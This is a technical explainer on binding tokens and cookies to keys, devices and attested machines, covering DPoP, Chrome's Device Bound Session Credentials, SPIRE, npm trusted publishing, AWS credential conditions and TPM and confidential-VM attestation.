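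FAPI 2.0, a security profile from the OpenID Foundation for open banking and similar services, requires access tokens to be bound to a key using either DPoP or mutual TLS. WorkOS notes that the protocol underlying the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request. Such rules are easier to enforce when applications that ignore them cannot connect. There seem to be no public figures for the share of OAuth tokens bound to a key.

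The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, still uses bearer tokens. Its current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, make authorization optional, but a client that follows them must send its token in the bearer format. They do not mention DPoP or mutual TLS. They require each server to refuse tokens issued for a different server. This prevents a dishonest server from reusing a customer's token elsewhere, but a thief can still present a stolen token to the server it was meant for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) lists measures against such theft: secure storage, short-lived access tokens and, for applications that cannot keep a secret, a new refresh token at each use.

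The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement lists six changes to authorization in the July release, none of which ties an access token to a key. In August, the maintainers made it a priority to finalise a DPoP specification and get it adopted. The work was still unfinished in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November, which assigns it to a working group that is only now forming. The project's index of proposals has no DPoP entry among those accepted or final. The maintainers have also moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. The window for reviewing proposals closes in mid-January, so DPoP would have to be ready by then to be included.

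## Keeping the key inside the device

If the private key used for DPoP or mutual TLS is in a file, the token is bound to whoever has that file. A security chip can create a key that programs on the machine can use but not copy, which binds the token to the machine.

### Keys that software can use but not export

On most Windows PCs, the chip is a TPM. When a program requests a new signing key, the TPM generates the pair internally and marks the private key as fixed to this chip. The TPM has little storage, so it usually returns the private key to the program to save on disk, encrypted so that only this TPM can decrypt it. To sign a message, the program sends the encrypted key and a hash of the message to the TPM, which decrypts the key internally and returns only the signature. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside the company's chips, works similarly.

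Malware on the machine can still request signatures, but it cannot take the key away.

*Device-Bound Session Credentials* (Birgisson and Monsen, 2023) points out that a browser has to read a cookie to send it, so malware with the same rights as the browser can read it too. With a private key, the browser needs only the signatures, so a better-protected part of the system can hold the key.

However, TPMs are slow. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* gives Chrome's measurements on Windows as a median of 200 milliseconds per signature and 600 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. If a web page made 100 requests and the TPM had to sign a separate DPoP proof for each, the signing alone would take about 20 seconds.

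### Device Bound Session Credentials

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google developed for Chrome, needs a signature only every few minutes. The website still uses cookies, but they expire quickly, and the browser needs the chip to renew them. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome's guide for developers, uses a 30-day login cookie as the example:

1. The user logs in. The site sends the 30-day cookie and a header asking the browser to register a key.
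2. Chrome has the chip create a key pair for this session alone. It sends the public key to the site in a signed message, which also contains a random challenge if the site supplied one.
3. The site checks the signature, stores the public key with the session, and replaces the 30-day cookie with one that lasts ten minutes.
4. Chrome attaches the new cookie to its requests as it would any other.
5. Once the cookie has expired, Chrome holds back the next request and asks the site for a new cookie. The site replies with a challenge, Chrome has the chip sign it, and the site checks the signature with the stored public key. It then sends another ten-minute cookie, and Chrome releases the request.

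With the header names in the draft standard, W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the renewal looks like this:

```
POST /RefreshEndpoint
Sec-Secure-Session-Id: "session_id"

403 Forbidden
Secure-Session-Challenge: "challenge_value";id="session_id"

POST /RefreshEndpoint
Sec-Secure-Session-Id: "session_id"
Secure-Session-Response: (the challenge, signed by the chip)

200 OK
Set-Cookie: auth_cookie=short_lived_grant; Max-Age=600; ...
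```

The 403 code usually means a refusal, but here it is a normal step.

A site has to change its login response and add two addresses, one for registration and one for renewal. Its other pages check cookies as before. W3C's architecture reviewers would have preferred a lower-level design, according to the discussion under *Intent to Ship* (2026), a notice from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. That design would give sites direct access to protected keys, but each site would have to build its own way of interrupting requests to collect signatures. Google's developers kept their design because they thought it was easier to deploy, and they said feedback from trials supported this.

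### How long a stolen cookie works

A stolen cookie works for its lifetime minus its age when the thief took it. If the theft happens at a random moment, that is half the lifetime on average. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the chip:

| Cookie lifetime | Longest use after theft | Average use after theft | Signatures in eight hours of browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, unbound | 30 days | 15 days | none |
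| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 48 |
| 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 90 seconds | 160 |

Cutting the cookie's lifetime from 30 days to ten minutes shortens the time a thief can use it by a factor of 4,320, but only if the server refuses expired cookies. The `Max-Age=600` in the example sets when the browser discards the cookie, and a thief can ignore it.

The table also covers only a single theft. Malware that stays on the machine can copy each new cookie as it arrives. If it runs for three days before someone removes it, the thief has access for up to three days and ten minutes. With the unbound cookie, access could continue for 30 days after the clean-up.

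A thief may still have time to use a stolen cookie that lasts only ten minutes. The ARTEX agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes, and half of all ten-minute cookies stolen at random moments would have at least that long left. A three-minute cookie would have expired before the agent finished, but sites can't make cookies expire much sooner than that. The security researcher Scott Helme built a site where people can watch their browser renew a cookie, and Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev* explains that lifetimes under three minutes kept hitting limits on TPM signing.

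### The rollout in Chrome

Google announced a prototype in *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* in April 2024 and tested it on some Google accounts in Chrome Beta. It expected about half of desktop users to have suitable hardware at first. Two origin trials followed, in which websites could sign up to test the unfinished feature on real visitors. The first covered Chrome versions 135 to 139, and the second covered versions 142 to 144 and ended in early February 2026. Google also opened a beta in July 2025 for customers of Workspace, its office suite.

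DBSC first shipped on Windows in Chrome 145, although Google's pages differ on the version. Google (2026) began releasing Chrome 145 on 10 February, and its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a gradual rollout of DBSC from that version. On 9 April, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced "public availability" in Chrome 146, which is also the minimum version for Workspace. DBSC became generally available to Workspace customers on 28 May, switched on by default.

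The Mac rollout began with Chrome 147 and is also gradual. In August, Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* found that Google had switched the feature off for some Macs, which served as a comparison group.

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that DBSC protects. Google does not appear to have published a figure, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the effect is or whether thieves moved on to unprotected sessions. Google could provide better evidence by releasing the results from the comparison groups.

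Report URI, a web-security monitoring service that Helme works on, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that 67.7% of the service's active sessions were bound three weeks later. Its users are mostly developers and security professionals, so the share on an ordinary site may well differ. In September, Helme described Chrome as the only browser with DBSC. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), a login-software vendor's guide updated in October, says that Microsoft's Edge lists it in version 147. Firefox and Safari do not have it.

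### Falling back to an ordinary cookie

A browser without DBSC ignores the registration header, and its user stays logged in with an ordinary cookie. A site can therefore turn on DBSC without locking anyone out, but those users remain unprotected. In Workspace, sessions that started before the feature arrived also stay unbound until the user signs out and in again.

Chrome sometimes cannot renew a bound session's short-lived cookie because the TPM, which serves the whole computer, is busy or over its limit, or because the site's renewal address is down. Chrome can then send the request without that cookie. Rubery suggests that sites keep a second, long-lived cookie so that they can tell such failures from visitors who never logged in. But if the long-lived cookie alone gives access to the account, a thief needs to steal only that cookie. Sites should therefore require the short-lived cookie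 for anything sensitive, as Rubery recommends.

Chrome can also send a header that gives the reason it skipped a renewal, such as `quota_exceeded` when there have been too many TPM operations. A site should not relax its checks because of this header, since a thief can send it too.

Mistakes on the server can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes one at Report URI. After a login, the browser registered its key while loading the user's first page. The page had read the session record before the registration finished, then saved its old copy over the new one, which deleted the binding. The server then treated the browser as one that did not support DBSC and accepted the plain cookie, even though its logs showed a successful registration.

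Another bug logged out legitimate users. A browser sent a request 205 milliseconds into a renewal that took 1,235 milliseconds. The new cookie had not arrived, so the request carried the old one, which the server treated as stolen. Report URI now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time.

Companies that use Google Workspace can refuse unbound sessions for chosen applications. Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* explains that doing so blocks users on unsupported platforms, and that enforcement starts only after a grace period after each sign-in. The restriction covers web applications on desktop computers but not mobile apps or APIs, so it would not apply to tokens like those stolen from Drift's customers.

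### Why the website cannot check for a chip

The site receives a public key and valid signatures, but no evidence of where the private key is stored, which could be in a TPM or in a file. In terms of the acceptance rule in the first section, DBSC proves possession and freshness but not the key's context.

A TPM could supply that proof. Manufacturers give each one a permanent key, usually with a certificate, and the chip can use this key to certify others it holds. But if Chrome passed the proof to every website, sites could recognise the same computer across different accounts, even after its owner cleared all cookies. DBSC avoids this by creating a new key for each session and deleting it when the user clears the site's data.

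An intermediary could confirm that a key is in some genuine chip without revealing which one. But websites would still learn what hardware their visitors have, and could turn away people with older or unusual machines. In its 2024 announcement, Google committed to preventing this and suggested it might support software keys for everyone, so that sites could not distinguish visitors by their hardware. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is still exploring software keys for devices without secure hardware. Helme left them out of Report URI's open-source DBSC library because a server might treat a software key as a hardware key.

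Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) offers the least protection when malware is already on the machine at login. The malware can register a key it generated, or one in a TPM the attacker owns, and the attacker can then renew the session from elsewhere until the session ends. W3C's draft lists this attack among those that DBSC does not prevent. Malware that arrives after login could create the same opportunity by deleting the browser's cookies and waiting for the user to log in again.

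Proof that a key is held in a genuine chip would expose a key the attacker made in software, but not one held in the attacker's own TPM. The site can detect that second kind only if it already has a way to identify the right device. W3C's explainer outlines an extension for companies, DBSC(E), that ties each session key to a device key. If the company set up the device key before malware infected the machine, the malware cannot substitute another machine's key.

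A similar problem arises when people log in to a site through a separate login service, such as their company's. Many login services do not ask for the password again if the user is already signed in, so malware can start a new session at the site with its own key. Under the draft, the site accepts only the key that already protects the session at the login service. Both the site and the login service have to publish their consent to this, because a shared key could otherwise help them track people.

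### Entra token protection and passkeys

Microsoft Entra, the login service behind Microsoft 365, ties the refresh token it issues at sign-in to a device that the company has registered. Windows keeps the device's keys in the TPM where there is one. With token protection, an administrator can make Entra reject refresh tokens that are not bound to a device. Microsoft designed token protection first for desktop applications such as Outlook and Teams, whereas DBSC protects cookies in a browser. A stolen access token can still work until it expires, as a stolen DBSC cookie can.

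Identifying the device is less of a privacy problem here, because the employer usually knows who has which laptop. But Entra can also issue properly bound tokens to devices that attackers have registered, like those in the Huntress campaign.

Passkeys protect the login. A passkey is a key pair for one website, and the browser uses it only at that site's origin, which is essentially its web address. The signature the passkey produces at login also covers the origin, so a fake login page cannot obtain a signature that the real site would accept. Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, so they aren't tied to one machine. After the login, the site normally sends an ordinary cookie, which malware can steal.

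Google considered extending the passkey standard instead of creating DBSC. W3C's draft explains that passkeys are meant to last for years and involve the user each time, while a session key has to sign silently every few minutes and be deleted with the site's cookies. A site can use a passkey to prevent phishing at login and DBSC to protect the cookie afterwards.

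## Context vouched for by a cloud or build platform

A key in a TPM suits a laptop that one person keeps for years, but a company may start hundreds of copies of a cloud program in the morning and delete them by evening. Developers have often given such programs access to databases by storing a password or key in their configuration, where it can leak like the application secrets that ARTEX found on GitHub. With workload identity, the developer has no secret to store. The platform that runs the program already has a record of which machine it is on and who deployed it, so it checks facts like these and gives the running program a short-lived credential based on them.

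### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. A SPIRE installation has a central server and, on every machine, a small program called an agent (which has nothing to do with AI). An administrator first registers each workload with the server. An entry for a billing program might look like this:

```
identity:   spiffe://example.org/billing
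machines:   the production group
selectors:  k8s:ns:payments
            k8s:sa:billing
```

Selectors are properties that a process must have to receive the identity. These two come from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across many machines. The program must be in the `payments` namespace, which is one division of the system, and run under the `billing` service account. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

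1. The SPIRE agent proves which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. On AWS, it sends the server an identity document that AWS issued to the machine, and the server checks the document with AWS. A machine outside a cloud can use a key in its TPM, or a token that works only once.
2. The server gives the agent a certificate of its own and the registration entries for that machine only. The agent obtains identity documents for those entries in advance.
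3. The billing program asks the agent for its identity through a channel that only programs on the same machine can open. It sends no password. As Evertrust, a certificate-management company, explains, the kernel tells the agent the caller's process number and user account, so the caller cannot make them up.
4. The agent uses the process number to look up more properties, for example by asking Kubernetes which namespace the process is in. This is workload attestation.
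5. If the process has every property in the entry, the agent hands over the identity document.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a web server on the same machine and asks for the billing identity. The agent finds `k8s:ns:web` where the entry requires `k8s:ns:payments`, so it gives the intruder only the web server's identity.

This protection depends on how specific the selectors are. If the only selector is a user account, every program that runs under that account gets the identity. A selector with the hash of a container image limits the identity to that image. An intruder who controls the kernel can make a process look like the billing program or any other, and so collect every identity registered for that machine. The intruder cannot get identities registered for other machines this way, because the server does not send them to this agent.

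### Certificates and tokens

SPIRE issues identity documents in two forms, which protect very differently against theft.

The first is a certificate that contains the workload's identity and a public key. The workload also receives the private key, which it uses for mutual TLS. This key is normally kept in ordinary memory rather than a security chip, so malware that can read the workload's memory can steal both the key and the certificate. By default, a certificate lasts an hour, and the agent replaces it before it expires.

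The second form is a signed token that contains the identity, the intended recipient and an expiry time, but no key. It is therefore a bearer token, and a thief can replay it to the same recipient until it expires, which in SPIRE is after five minutes by default. The token is useful where a proxy ends the TLS connection, because the proxy can pass it on in a header. The certificate is safer when two programs connect directly.

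Neither form covers what the program does once it has its identity. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". If an attacker takes over the billing program while it is running, the agent will keep renewing the program's certificate.

### Build systems and npm

Build systems use the token form. GitHub Actions, for example, runs a project's tests and releases on temporary machines, following a workflow file in the project's repository. A workflow can ask GitHub for a signed token in the format of OpenID Connect, a standard for passing statements about identity, called claims, between services.

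The JavaScript package registry npm has accepted these tokens since July 2025 under the name "trusted publishing". A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may release a package. When that workflow runs, it gets a token from GitHub and sends it to npm. The registry checks GitHub's signature, compares the claims with the maintainer's settings, and returns a short-lived credential for uploading the package.

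GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than twenty claims, and npm gives maintainers settings for only a few of them:

| Claim | What it contains | npm's setting |
|---|---|---|
| `repository` | Owner and name of the repository | Required |
| `workflow_ref` | Path of the workflow file, and its branch | File name only |
| `environment` | A named deployment stage, such as "production" | Optional |
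| `ref` | The branch or tag that triggered the run | None |
| `event_name` | What started the run, such as a push of new code | None |
| `actor` | The account that started the run | None |

The missing branch setting matters because many projects let more people create branches than approve changes to the main one. Someone who can only create branches can put an altered copy of the release workflow on a new branch and run it there. The repository and file name still match, so npm accepts the release. Attackers have used this gap, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*. Maintainers can close it by filling in the optional environment setting and restricting that environment to chosen branches in GitHub.

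A package can have up to ten of these configurations, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a token needs to match only one. A loose configuration for test releases therefore weakens a strict one for final releases.

Older credentials can also undo the protection. After a maintainer sets up trusted publishing on npm, a stolen long-lived npm token still works until the maintainer changes a separate setting to disallow such tokens. npm's documentation explains that trusted publishing supplements the older methods, although GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow.

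The token's claims don't show whether the job ran the code its maintainers intended. A release job typically downloads tools and packages from many other projects, and any of them may be able to read the job's token. According to SLSA, a project that sets security levels for software builds, the attackers who compromised the TanStack packages in May 2026 took a token from a build machine's memory and published with it. The npm documentation is therefore wrong to say that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". A short lifetime gives little protection against code already running in the job. A sample token from Forgejo, another code-hosting platform, is valid for an hour.

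No claim can supply the missing fact, so npm now offers a human check through staged publishing, which GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced in May. The workflow can only place a release in a queue, and a maintainer must then approve it with a second login factor. Since September, new configurations have allowed only staging by default, but those from before 20 May still publish directly unless the maintainer replaces them. Approval helps only if the maintainer notices a problem with the release.

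### When a genuine claim misleads

Cloud providers accept GitHub's tokens as well, and their customers usually check one combined claim, the subject. For a run on the main branch it looks like this:

```
repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main
```

If the job uses an environment, the environment's name replaces the branch, so a rule that matches the environment no longer checks the branch.

Names can also change hands. If octo-org gives up its name on GitHub, a stranger can register it, create a repository called octo-repo and get tokens with the same subject. Any cloud account that still trusts the old subject will let the stranger in. GitHub (2026) addressed this by adding permanent numbers for the owner and the repository:

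```
repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main
```

Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have the new format. Older ones keep the old format until someone renames or transfers them or the owner opts in.

GitHub's first attempt, in April, used a hyphen instead of the @ sign. GitHub names can contain hyphens, so an attacker could register the organisation `octo-org-123456`, whose old-style subject would match the real octo-org's new one. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how a researcher reproduced this with test accounts and reported it. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The flaw did not affect PyPI, the Python package registry, which checks the owner's number in a separate claim and ignores the subject.

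GitHub's signature on each of these tokens was valid, but the relying party mistakenly treated a name as proof of who owned it.

### Tying AWS credentials to a machine

The agent that attacked Perplexity sought the temporary credentials that AWS gives its virtual machines. By default, these credentials work from anywhere. Since March 2023, AWS has recorded in each credential where it was issued, and a customer can require that requests come from the same place.

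The check uses AWS's condition keys, which are named values that a policy can compare. `aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc` and `aws:Ec2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4` give the private network and main private address of the machine that received the credential. `aws:SourceVpc` and `aws:VpcSourceIp` give the network the current request came through and the address it came from. AWS fills in all four, so the sender cannot alter them.

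An example policy in the AWS documentation compares the two pairs. In plain form, it has two rules:

```
Deny the request if
    aws:SourceVpc differs from aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc
    and ec2:SourceInstanceARN is present
    and aws:ViaAWSService is not true

Deny the request if
    aws:VpcSourceIp differs from aws:Ec2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4
    and ec2:SourceInstanceARN is present
    and aws:ViaAWSService is not true
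```

The second line of each rule limits it to credentials that AWS issued to virtual machines. The third line exempts AWS services that act on the machine's behalf, such as the key service that decrypts a stored file.

Suppose AWS issued a credential to a machine with the address 10.0.1.25 in network A:

| Source of the request | `aws:SourceVpc` | `aws:VpcSourceIp` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine itself | A | 10.0.1.25 | Not denied |
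| Another machine in network A | A | 10.0.1.40 | Denied by the second rule |
| A thief's own AWS network, numbered the same way | B | 10.0.1.25 | Denied by the first rule |
| A thief's laptop, over the internet | absent | absent | Denied by both |
| The machine itself, over the internet | absent | absent | Denied by both |

The last row shows the policy's main drawback. AWS fills in the two request keys only if the request goes through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's network and an AWS service. The customer therefore needs an endpoint for every service the machine uses, or an exemption for each service without one. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* (2023) shows how to exempt particular services or machines, but where an exemption applies, a stolen credential works from anywhere.

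The name `aws:SourceVpc` is also slightly misleading. The AWS Community post *Can we use aws:SourceVpc condition without a VPC endpoint* points out that the endpoint adds this value. If a company links two networks and a machine in network B uses an endpoint in network A, the value will be A. A thief on that machine could therefore pass the first rule with a credential from network A. The second rule would still stop them, because AWS does not let customers link networks directly if their addresses overlap. The first rule would also block legitimate machines at a company that routes all its networks through one shared set of endpoints.

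### How hard each signal is to fake

Relying parties use many other signs of where a request comes from. The table ranks the common ones from easiest to hardest to fake:

| Signal | Who sets it | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the browser or program | The sender | The expected text |
| Private IP address alone | Whoever runs the private network | A private network of their own |
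| Public IP address | The internet provider | A proxy or hacked machine in the right place |
| Identified private network | The cloud platform | Control of a machine that can use that network |
| Signed platform claims | The platform | A copied token, a misleading name or the platform's signing key |

AWS warns customers in its documentation not to rely on the user agent string to block unauthorized requests, because senders can set it to anything. Attackers who copy the string used by the victim's own software are also harder to spot in the victim's logs.

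Private addresses are unique only within one network, and anyone can set up another network that uses the same addresses. Researchers at the security company Hunters did this in a test, using credentials from a second account that played the victim. Hunters' *Detecting Obfuscated Attacker IPs in AWS* shows that an attacker can choose the address that appears in the victim's logs this way. AWS therefore tells customers to always check the network along with the private address.

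A public address is harder to fake because replies have to reach the sender, but an attacker can use someone else's. Residential proxy services route customers' traffic through home internet connections, sometimes without the householders' knowledge. When US authorities shut down one such service, 911 S5, in May 2024, they said it had used more than 19 million addresses. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard had used residential proxies when it broke into the company, so its traffic came from addresses that legitimate users also used. Blocking Tor and cloud hosts does not stop traffic from a home in the victim's own city. Allowing only a short list of addresses is much stronger, because the attacker then needs a machine behind one of them.

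If a credential works only from an identified private network, an attacker has to break into that network or trick a machine there into sending requests. Signed claims are harder still to forge. In the known failures, the signatures were genuine, but the tokens had been copied or the names were ambiguous.

The claims in a build token are hard to fake, but they describe the machine that requested the token and stay the same when a thief presents it from somewhere else. A network condition is easier to satisfy dishonestly, though AWS checks it against each request. The two work well together, and AWS lets customers require both particular claims and a particular network when, for example, a program exchanges an OpenID Connect token for AWS credentials. This combination suits build machines inside the customer's own network better than the shared ones that GitHub provides.

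All these signals depend on the platform's honesty and the security of its signing keys. A cloud company, or an intruder with enough control over its systems, could issue a valid identity to any program. A customer who does not want to rely on the cloud company's word needs evidence signed by the machine's own hardware.

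## Proving what a machine is running before giving it a credential

With remote attestation, an issuer can check the hardware's signed hashes of a machine's software, called measurements, before it grants a credential.

### Roles in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) gives names to the parties involved. Suppose a company runs an invoicing program on a rented virtual machine (VM). The program needs a token to read the customer database, and the company wants only the approved version of the program to get one.

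| Role | In the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The VM and the processor it runs on | Evidence: signed measurements of the loaded software |
| Endorser | The chip maker | A certificate for the key that signs the evidence |
| Reference value provider | The team that builds the invoicing program | The expected measurements |
| Verifier | A checking service that the company trusts | A signed result, after comparing the evidence with a policy |
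| Relying party | The token issuer | The decision to grant or refuse the token |

One organisation can fill several roles, and a small company might run the verifier and the issuer on the same server. A separate verifier is useful because each chip maker has its own format for evidence, and the verifier can handle them all and report its results in a single format.

In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and can show it to many relying parties until it expires. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. This gives the relying party a newer result, but the verifier has to be available for every decision. The relying party may also see details the machine's owner would prefer to keep private, such as an outdated firmware version.

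### Why nobody can undo a measurement

A TPM has between eight and 24 registers for measurements, and each can hold one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement, and the chip then computes:

```
new value = hash(old value joined with measurement)
```

When the machine starts, the register contains zeros. The first code in the firmware hashes the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system), extends the register with that hash, and only then runs the boot loader. The boot loader does the same with the kernel:

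```
r0 = 00000000...
r1 = hash(r0 joined with hash(boot loader))
r2 = hash(r1 joined with hash(kernel))
```

Suppose an intruder has replaced the kernel on the disk. The boot loader measures the replacement before starting it, so the register already contains a different value, x2, when the bad kernel executes its first instruction. The bad kernel now controls the machine and can extend the register as often as it likes. But to turn x2 into r2, it would need a measurement m for which:

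```
hash(x2 joined with m) = hash(r1 joined with hash(good kernel))
```

A hash collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct one if the algorithm is sound. The bad kernel could also try to return the register to its earlier value, r1, and continue from there, but that is just as hard. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the calculation is one-way, so measurements cannot be removed.

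Extending a register with measurement A and then B gives a different value from extending it with B and then A, so an intruder cannot hide that their code ran before the security software. Only a restart resets the register to zeros, and it also runs the first code again.

Nothing measures that first code. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) uses the term "root of trust" for a component that has to work correctly because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Manufacturers can protect the code by storing it in read-only memory, or by making the hardware accept only signed updates.

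The hash algorithm also has to be secure. TPM 1.2, the older version of the standard, uses SHA-1, and researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An insider could prepare such a pair, get the harmless file approved, and install the other. TPM 2.0 supports SHA-256, which has so far resisted such attacks.

### The signed quote

The verifier cannot tell from a register's value which programs were measured, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement. Malware can edit the log because it is an ordinary file, so the verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. If the bad kernel writes the good kernel's hash into the log, the verifier computes r2, which does not match the x2 in the register.

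To get the register's value from a distance, the verifier sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a quote:

```
quote = sign(attestation key, register values and nonce)
```

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, specify the verifier's checks for equipment such as routers. The verifier should not trust the device if any of the following is true:

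- The signature on the quote is wrong.
- The nonce is not the one it sent, which may mean that the quote is a recording.
- The log does not reproduce the register values.
- An entry in the log that matters does not match a known good value, or breaks the verifier's policy.
- The answer took too long to arrive.

The attestation key signs only quotes that the TPM has put together itself. If it signed whatever software gave it, malware could have it sign a false quote. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier knows that the attestation key is in a real TPM. The verifier uses the endorsement key, the chip's permanent key from the manufacturer, to confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same chip.

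### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A rented VM usually has a software imitation of a TPM rather than a physical one of its own. The imitation comes from the hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to divide one physical machine among several customers. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can normally read the VM's memory, including the imitation TPM's keys.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that turn a whole VM into a TEE, called a confidential VM. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the VM's memory and keeps the hypervisor out, while programs inside run as usual. When the VM starts, the processor measures its initial contents. A program inside can then request a signed report containing this measurement, the firmware version, whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes chosen by the program. A verifier should require debugging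 to be off, because otherwise the host could look inside the VM.

On an AMD processor, the verifier checks the report through a chain of signatures:

```
AMD's root key          signs  AMD's intermediate key
AMD's intermediate key  signs  this chip's key
this chip's key         signs  the report
```

The verifier needs only AMD's public root key in advance, and Intel's chain works similarly. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the signing keys change with every security update to the platform. A machine with outdated firmware therefore cannot pass as updated, and the verifier can reject versions with known flaws.

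Large AI models run mostly on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode and can produce its own evidence showing that it is genuine, that the mode is on and debugging is off, and which firmware it loaded. This evidence comes with a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA. For an AI service that uses the GPU from a confidential VM, the verifier must therefore check one set of evidence against the main processor manufacturer's keys and the other against NVIDIA's, and confirm that both come from the same system.

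In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a chat protocol in which the user's computer checks the H100's evidence and agrees on an encryption key before sending a message. They found that the extra delay was negligible once the model was about the size of Qwen-32B (32 billion parameters).

### A 15-minute token for the invoicing program

Suppose the invoicing program runs in a confidential VM on an AMD processor. At 14:00 it needs a token, and the following happens:

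1. The program generates a key pair in the VM's protected memory. The hash of the public key is `a380...`.
2. The program asks the issuer for a token. The issuer gets a nonce, `7c1f...`, from the verifier and passes it on.
3. The program asks the processor for a report and supplies the nonce and the key's hash, 32 bytes each, as the 64 bytes of its choice:

```
measurement   9e41...
debugging     off
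firmware      23
report data   7c1f... a380...
signature     (by this chip's key)
```

4. The program sends the report and the public key to the issuer, with a signature to show that it has the private key. The issuer forwards the report to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the certificate chain, the chip's signature and the nonce. It then compares the report with its policy, which allows the measurements `9e41...` and `b207...` (the two approved builds), requires debugging to be off, and accepts firmware 22 or later. The report passes, and the verifier returns a signed result that includes `a380...`.
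6. The issuer hashes the public key it received and gets `a380...`, so the key came from the approved program. It issues a token tied to that key:

```
rights    read customer records
expires   14:15
key       a380...
```

7. The program sends the token to the database with a DPoP proof, a fresh signature for each request.

The database checks only the token and the proof, and never receives AMD's report.

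Suppose an administrator at the cloud company adds code to the VM image that sends every customer record to an outside address. The processor measures the altered image as `52b7...`, which is not in the policy, so the issuer refuses to issue a token. If the administrator changes the measurement in the report to `9e41...`, the chip's signature no longer matches. Reusing a genuine report from that morning fails because it contains the wrong nonce. Sending a fresh report from the real invoicing VM with a different public key also fails, because the hash of that key is not `a380...`.

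This works only if the measurement covers the altered part. The processor measures only what is in the VM's memory when the VM starts. If the VM later loads the invoicing program from an unprotected disk, the administrator can change the program there and the measurement will still be `9e41...`. To prevent this, the developers can put the disk's expected hash in the initial image and have the VM check the disk against it. The approved program must also never put a key it received from outside into its report.

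If the program writes the token to an error log and a thief copies it to another machine, the database refuses the thief's request. The thief cannot sign a DPoP proof with the right key, because that key is in the VM's memory.

A bug might leak the private key as well. With both the key and the token, the thief can read customer records from anywhere until 14:15. If the program keeps the same key when it renews its token, the thief only has to copy the next token to continue. If it creates a new key for each token, the thief's access ends at 14:15. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, found that someone who copies the private key for an attested web connection can pose as the attested server for as long as evidence for that key remains acceptable. Some designs attest a long-lived key, some renew the key periodically,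 and others attest a new key for each connection.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that uses this kind of key binding in the opposite direction, with the AI company's customers checking the server before they send it anything. The server generates a key pair inside a confidential VM and includes the public key in its report. The customer's program verifies the evidence and encrypts each request to that key, so Cohere's own load balancer cannot read the requests. On AMD machines, the program sends a new nonce and checks the processor's report itself. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a result that is valid for only a few minutes.

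### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

A token suits a program that needs access to someone else's service. Sometimes the program instead needs a secret that already exists, such as the key to an encrypted file. A key service can hold that secret and release it only after attestation:

1. The owner encrypts the file and gives the decryption key to the key service, along with a list of approved measurements. The encrypted file can be stored anywhere.
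2. The machine starts, generates a key pair in protected memory, and puts the hash of the public key in its evidence.
3. The key service checks the evidence, encrypts the file's key with the machine's public key, and sends it.
4. The machine decrypts the file's key, and then the file, inside protected memory.

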